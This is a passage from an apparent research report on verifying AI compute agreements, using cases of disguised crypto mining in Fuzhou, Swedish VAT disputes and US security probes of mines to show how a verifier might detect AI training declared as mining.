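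EIA did lack basic facts, as it knew both the location and capacity of fewer than half the mines it had identified. But mining had been growing for years, so the miners could reasonably argue that EIA could have consulted people first. The settlement left open the possibility that a regulator could ask these questions, but it suggests that an AI agreement would need clear legal authority to collect data from mines, and rules to keep the answers confidential, before any forms are sent out.

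EIA has since turned to surveys of data centres. These could cover some converted mines, but they would help check a mining claim only if operators had to report the electricity used for mining and for AI hosting separately. If an operator could report 300 MW simply as "data centre" use, a verifier would learn almost nothing about how the site divides its power.

### The supercomputing centre in Jiangxi

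In the best-documented cases of false declaration, operators hid a mine by telling the authorities that they were doing ordinary computing. A verifier under an AI agreement would worry about the opposite, AI computing declared as mining. The cases are still useful because investigators had to work out what the machines were really doing, as a verifier would.

The largest known case was in Fuzhou, in China's Jiangxi province. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) traces it to a trip to Germany by Xiao Yi, the city's Communist Party chief, and the businessman Lin Qingxing, after the price of bitcoin soared in December 2017. They signed an agreement with Genesis Mining, then one of the biggest mining companies, to build "supercomputing" centres costing more than $1.6 billion. Genesis would supply the machines, Lin's company would build and run the halls,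 and the city would provide land and political support. The city government announced room for half a million "super servers" without saying they would be used for mining.

Chinese state television later described how officials disguised the company's mining (Shen, 2023, *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*). The programme said the company had operated 160,000 mining machines between 2017 and 2020 and used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. Xiao had government departments invent statistics and move the company's electricity use into different categories. He also told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect it, and helped it raise 2.4 billion yuan (about $354 million) in loans and guarantees.

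A payment dispute between Genesis and Lin's company exposed the mine. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis its mining income, saying that Genesis was late with its electricity bills, and then redirected the coins to its own addresses. Genesis sued the following year for the return of 560,000 GPUs and 60,580 Antminer S9s. The case reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million GPUs. The Block reports that Genesis had also involved the German embassy, and that attention from senior officials made it hard to hide what the centre was doing.

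The two counts of machines may describe the same equipment, because miners usually put several GPUs in one computer. With six in each, 560,000 GPUs would fill about 93,000 computers, and adding the Antminers gives about 154,000 machines, close to the 160,000 reported on television. If each GPU drew 150 watts and each Antminer 1.3 kW, they would have needed about 160 MW in total, which is more than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 100,000 H100s.

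Shen (2023), in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, reports that a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison in August 2023. The court found that he had given mining companies financial and electricity-related support in breach of national rules, and that he had separately taken about 125 million yuan in bribes. The details of the staged inspections and invented statistics come from a confession televised on a state channel, so they should be treated with some caution. The lawsuit is better evidence of what was in the halls, because Genesis brought it while the project was still running and had to list the machines it wanted back.

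Fuzhou's electricity statistics would have misled a verifier, since the officials responsible for them were helping the operator. A short guided visit might not have helped either, because halls full of GPUs look much like what visitors expect of a supercomputing centre. The records that mattered belonged to Genesis, a foreign company that Fuzhou's officials didn't control. A verifier who doubts local records should therefore look for copies held by someone outside the local government's influence, such as the equipment's owner, its exporter or the national grid company.

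### Swedish data centres and value-added tax

In Sweden the dispute was about value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay on what they buy, normally at 25%. They can claim it back if they use the purchases to make sales that are also subject to VAT. The Swedish Tax Agency holds that mining doesn't qualify, because no identifiable customer pays the miner for a service. A company that spends 100 million kronor before VAT on machines can therefore recover 25 million if it sells computing, but nothing if it mines for itself.

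The Energy Mag's *Sweden Demands $90M from Crypto Miners in Allegedly Evaded Tax* (2024) summarises the Swedish tax agency's investigation of 21 data centres between 2020 and 2023. The agency concluded that 18 of them had deliberately hidden their mining, and it demanded 990 million kronor ($91 million). The companies had said they were selling computing power for AI, computer graphics or research, typically to customers abroad. Of the ten cases that had reached court by the time of the article, the companies lost eight, won one in part and won one completely.

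The agency had trouble establishing what the data centres were really doing, though unlike an outside researcher, it could demand contracts and invoices. *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022), the Swedish National Audit Office's review of a separate tax break on data centres' electricity, also mentions these continuing difficulties. Sweden ended that tax break in July 2023, partly because it had attracted miners. A company that claims to sell computing should be able to name a customer who can explain what it bought, and a foreign customer with no apparent use for the computing would be a reason to investigate further.

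Some of the disputes are mainly about law. The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners' Pivot to AI*, an article written with the help of an AI program, reports that HIVE, the former Ethereum miner, says its Swedish subsidiaries sold hashrate to customers as a service. HIVE is therefore contesting how the tax agency taxes the work more than whether the machines were producing hashes. Two courts have ruled against the subsidiaries. In July 2026, HIVE applied to take the case to Sweden's highest administrative court, and it has set aside 822 million kronor ($84.7 million) in case it loses.

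The dispute with Northern Data, a German company that moved from mining to AI, has gone beyond tax audits. In September 2025 investigators searched premises in Frankfurt, Boden and Luleå and arrested four people over suspected VAT fraud of more than €100 million. The company says the authorities misunderstood both its GPU cloud business and its older mining operations. No court has found it guilty of a crime, so its sites are not yet a proven case of false declaration.

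The agency is still finding new cases. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* reports that the agency has assessed six companies in Boden, a northern town with cheap hydropower, for nearly 540 million kronor in a review covering 2024 to 2026. The authorities say the same practices continued after the public broadcaster SVT Norrbotten reported on them in 2024.

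Boden's local council now promotes one of these companies as an AI business. The council's *Data Center Makes AI Push in Boden* (2025) describes how HIVE spent $66 million on new equipment in 2021, including GPUs bought by its subsidiary Bikupa Datacenter, and presents the purchase as an opportunity for AI. Bikupa is one of the subsidiaries in the VAT dispute. Ownership doesn't show what the GPUs were used for in a particular year, so to check a past period the verifier needs pool records, customer contracts or readings saved at the time.

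Tax rules also affect which false claim an operator would want to make. A Swedish operator that mines can save money by claiming to sell computing, but one that hid AI hosting behind a mining claim would have to give up its VAT refund. If the computers cost $26 million a megawatt, the refund on them alone would be about $6.5 million a megawatt, or $65 million for 10 MW. To collect it, the operator would have to tell the tax agency that it sold computing, which would contradict what it had told the verifier. A well-funded operator could accept the loss, but comparing the two declarations would take a verifier little effort.

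### Mines as a security concern

Governments have also investigated mines for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell a mining site within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which houses nuclear missiles. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne Cloud Computing* (2024) cites concerns about the site's location and about foreign-made mining equipment that might make spying easier. Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024) adds that the company had 120 days to sell, under government supervision.

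The government accepted that the site was a mine, but it learned of the purchase late. MineOne bought the land in June 2022 without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. CFIUS began investigating after a tip from the public, and MineOne filed the paperwork only after that. A mine is hard to hide, but its ownership can go unnoticed until someone who lives or works nearby reports it.

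CFIUS could have let MineOne keep the site under agreed conditions, but the law allows this only if the government can verify and monitor those conditions. CFIUS decided that no agreement would meet that standard. An agreement about AI chips might be easier to check, because counting chips is much simpler than ruling out every way that equipment might spy on a missile base.

Bitmain, which makes most of the world's mining machines, has faced a similar inquiry. The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg report on the inquiry, which was called Operation Red Sunset and led by the Department of Homeland Security. Officials wanted to know whether anyone in China could control the machines remotely to spy or to disrupt the American power grid. ForkLog's *Bloomberg Reports on US Investigation into Bitmain* notes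 that a Senate Intelligence Committee report in July 2025 had warned of "a number of alarming vulnerabilities" in the devices. Bitmain called the allegations false and said it couldn't control the machines remotely.

Tom's Hardware's *Homeland Security thinks Chinese firm's Bitcoin mining chips could be used for espionage* reports that officials intercepted some of Bitmain's shipments, took machines apart and tested the chips and code. Customs officers could do a simpler check of a mining claim under an AI agreement by opening a few crates from each shipment, confirming that the boxes contained ASICs and recording the serial numbers. An inspector could later look for the same numbers in the hall.

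### Evidence of AI hidden behind a mining claim

As of late 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an operator claiming to mine cryptocurrency to hide AI training. There is also no public case of restricted AI chips, which US export rules keep out of certain countries, turning up at a former mining site.

This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because hardly anyone has looked. The Swedish Tax Agency investigated 21 data centres for hidden mining and concluded that 18 had it, although it presumably chose suspicious ones. No regulator is known to have made a similar search of mines for hidden AI chips.

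Operators have also had little reason to hide AI work. No international agreement limits training runs, and publicly listed miners want investors to know about their AI contracts. A company that hid AI chips in a supposed mine would find it harder to attract customers.

Export controls are the main exception, because someone who has obtained restricted chips needs somewhere to hide them. A mine would be poor cover in China, where mining is banned and, as Fortune reported, provincial authorities have traced miners through their internet addresses. Russia is more plausible because mining is legal there, the country has about 17% of the world's hashrate by Hashrate Index's estimate, and American rules bar the sale of advanced AI chips to it. But no such case is publicly known in Russia either.

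An agreement to limit AI training would give operators in many more countries a reason to claim falsely that their sites mine cryptocurrency. The lack of known cases so far is therefore weak evidence of how common such claims would become under an agreement.
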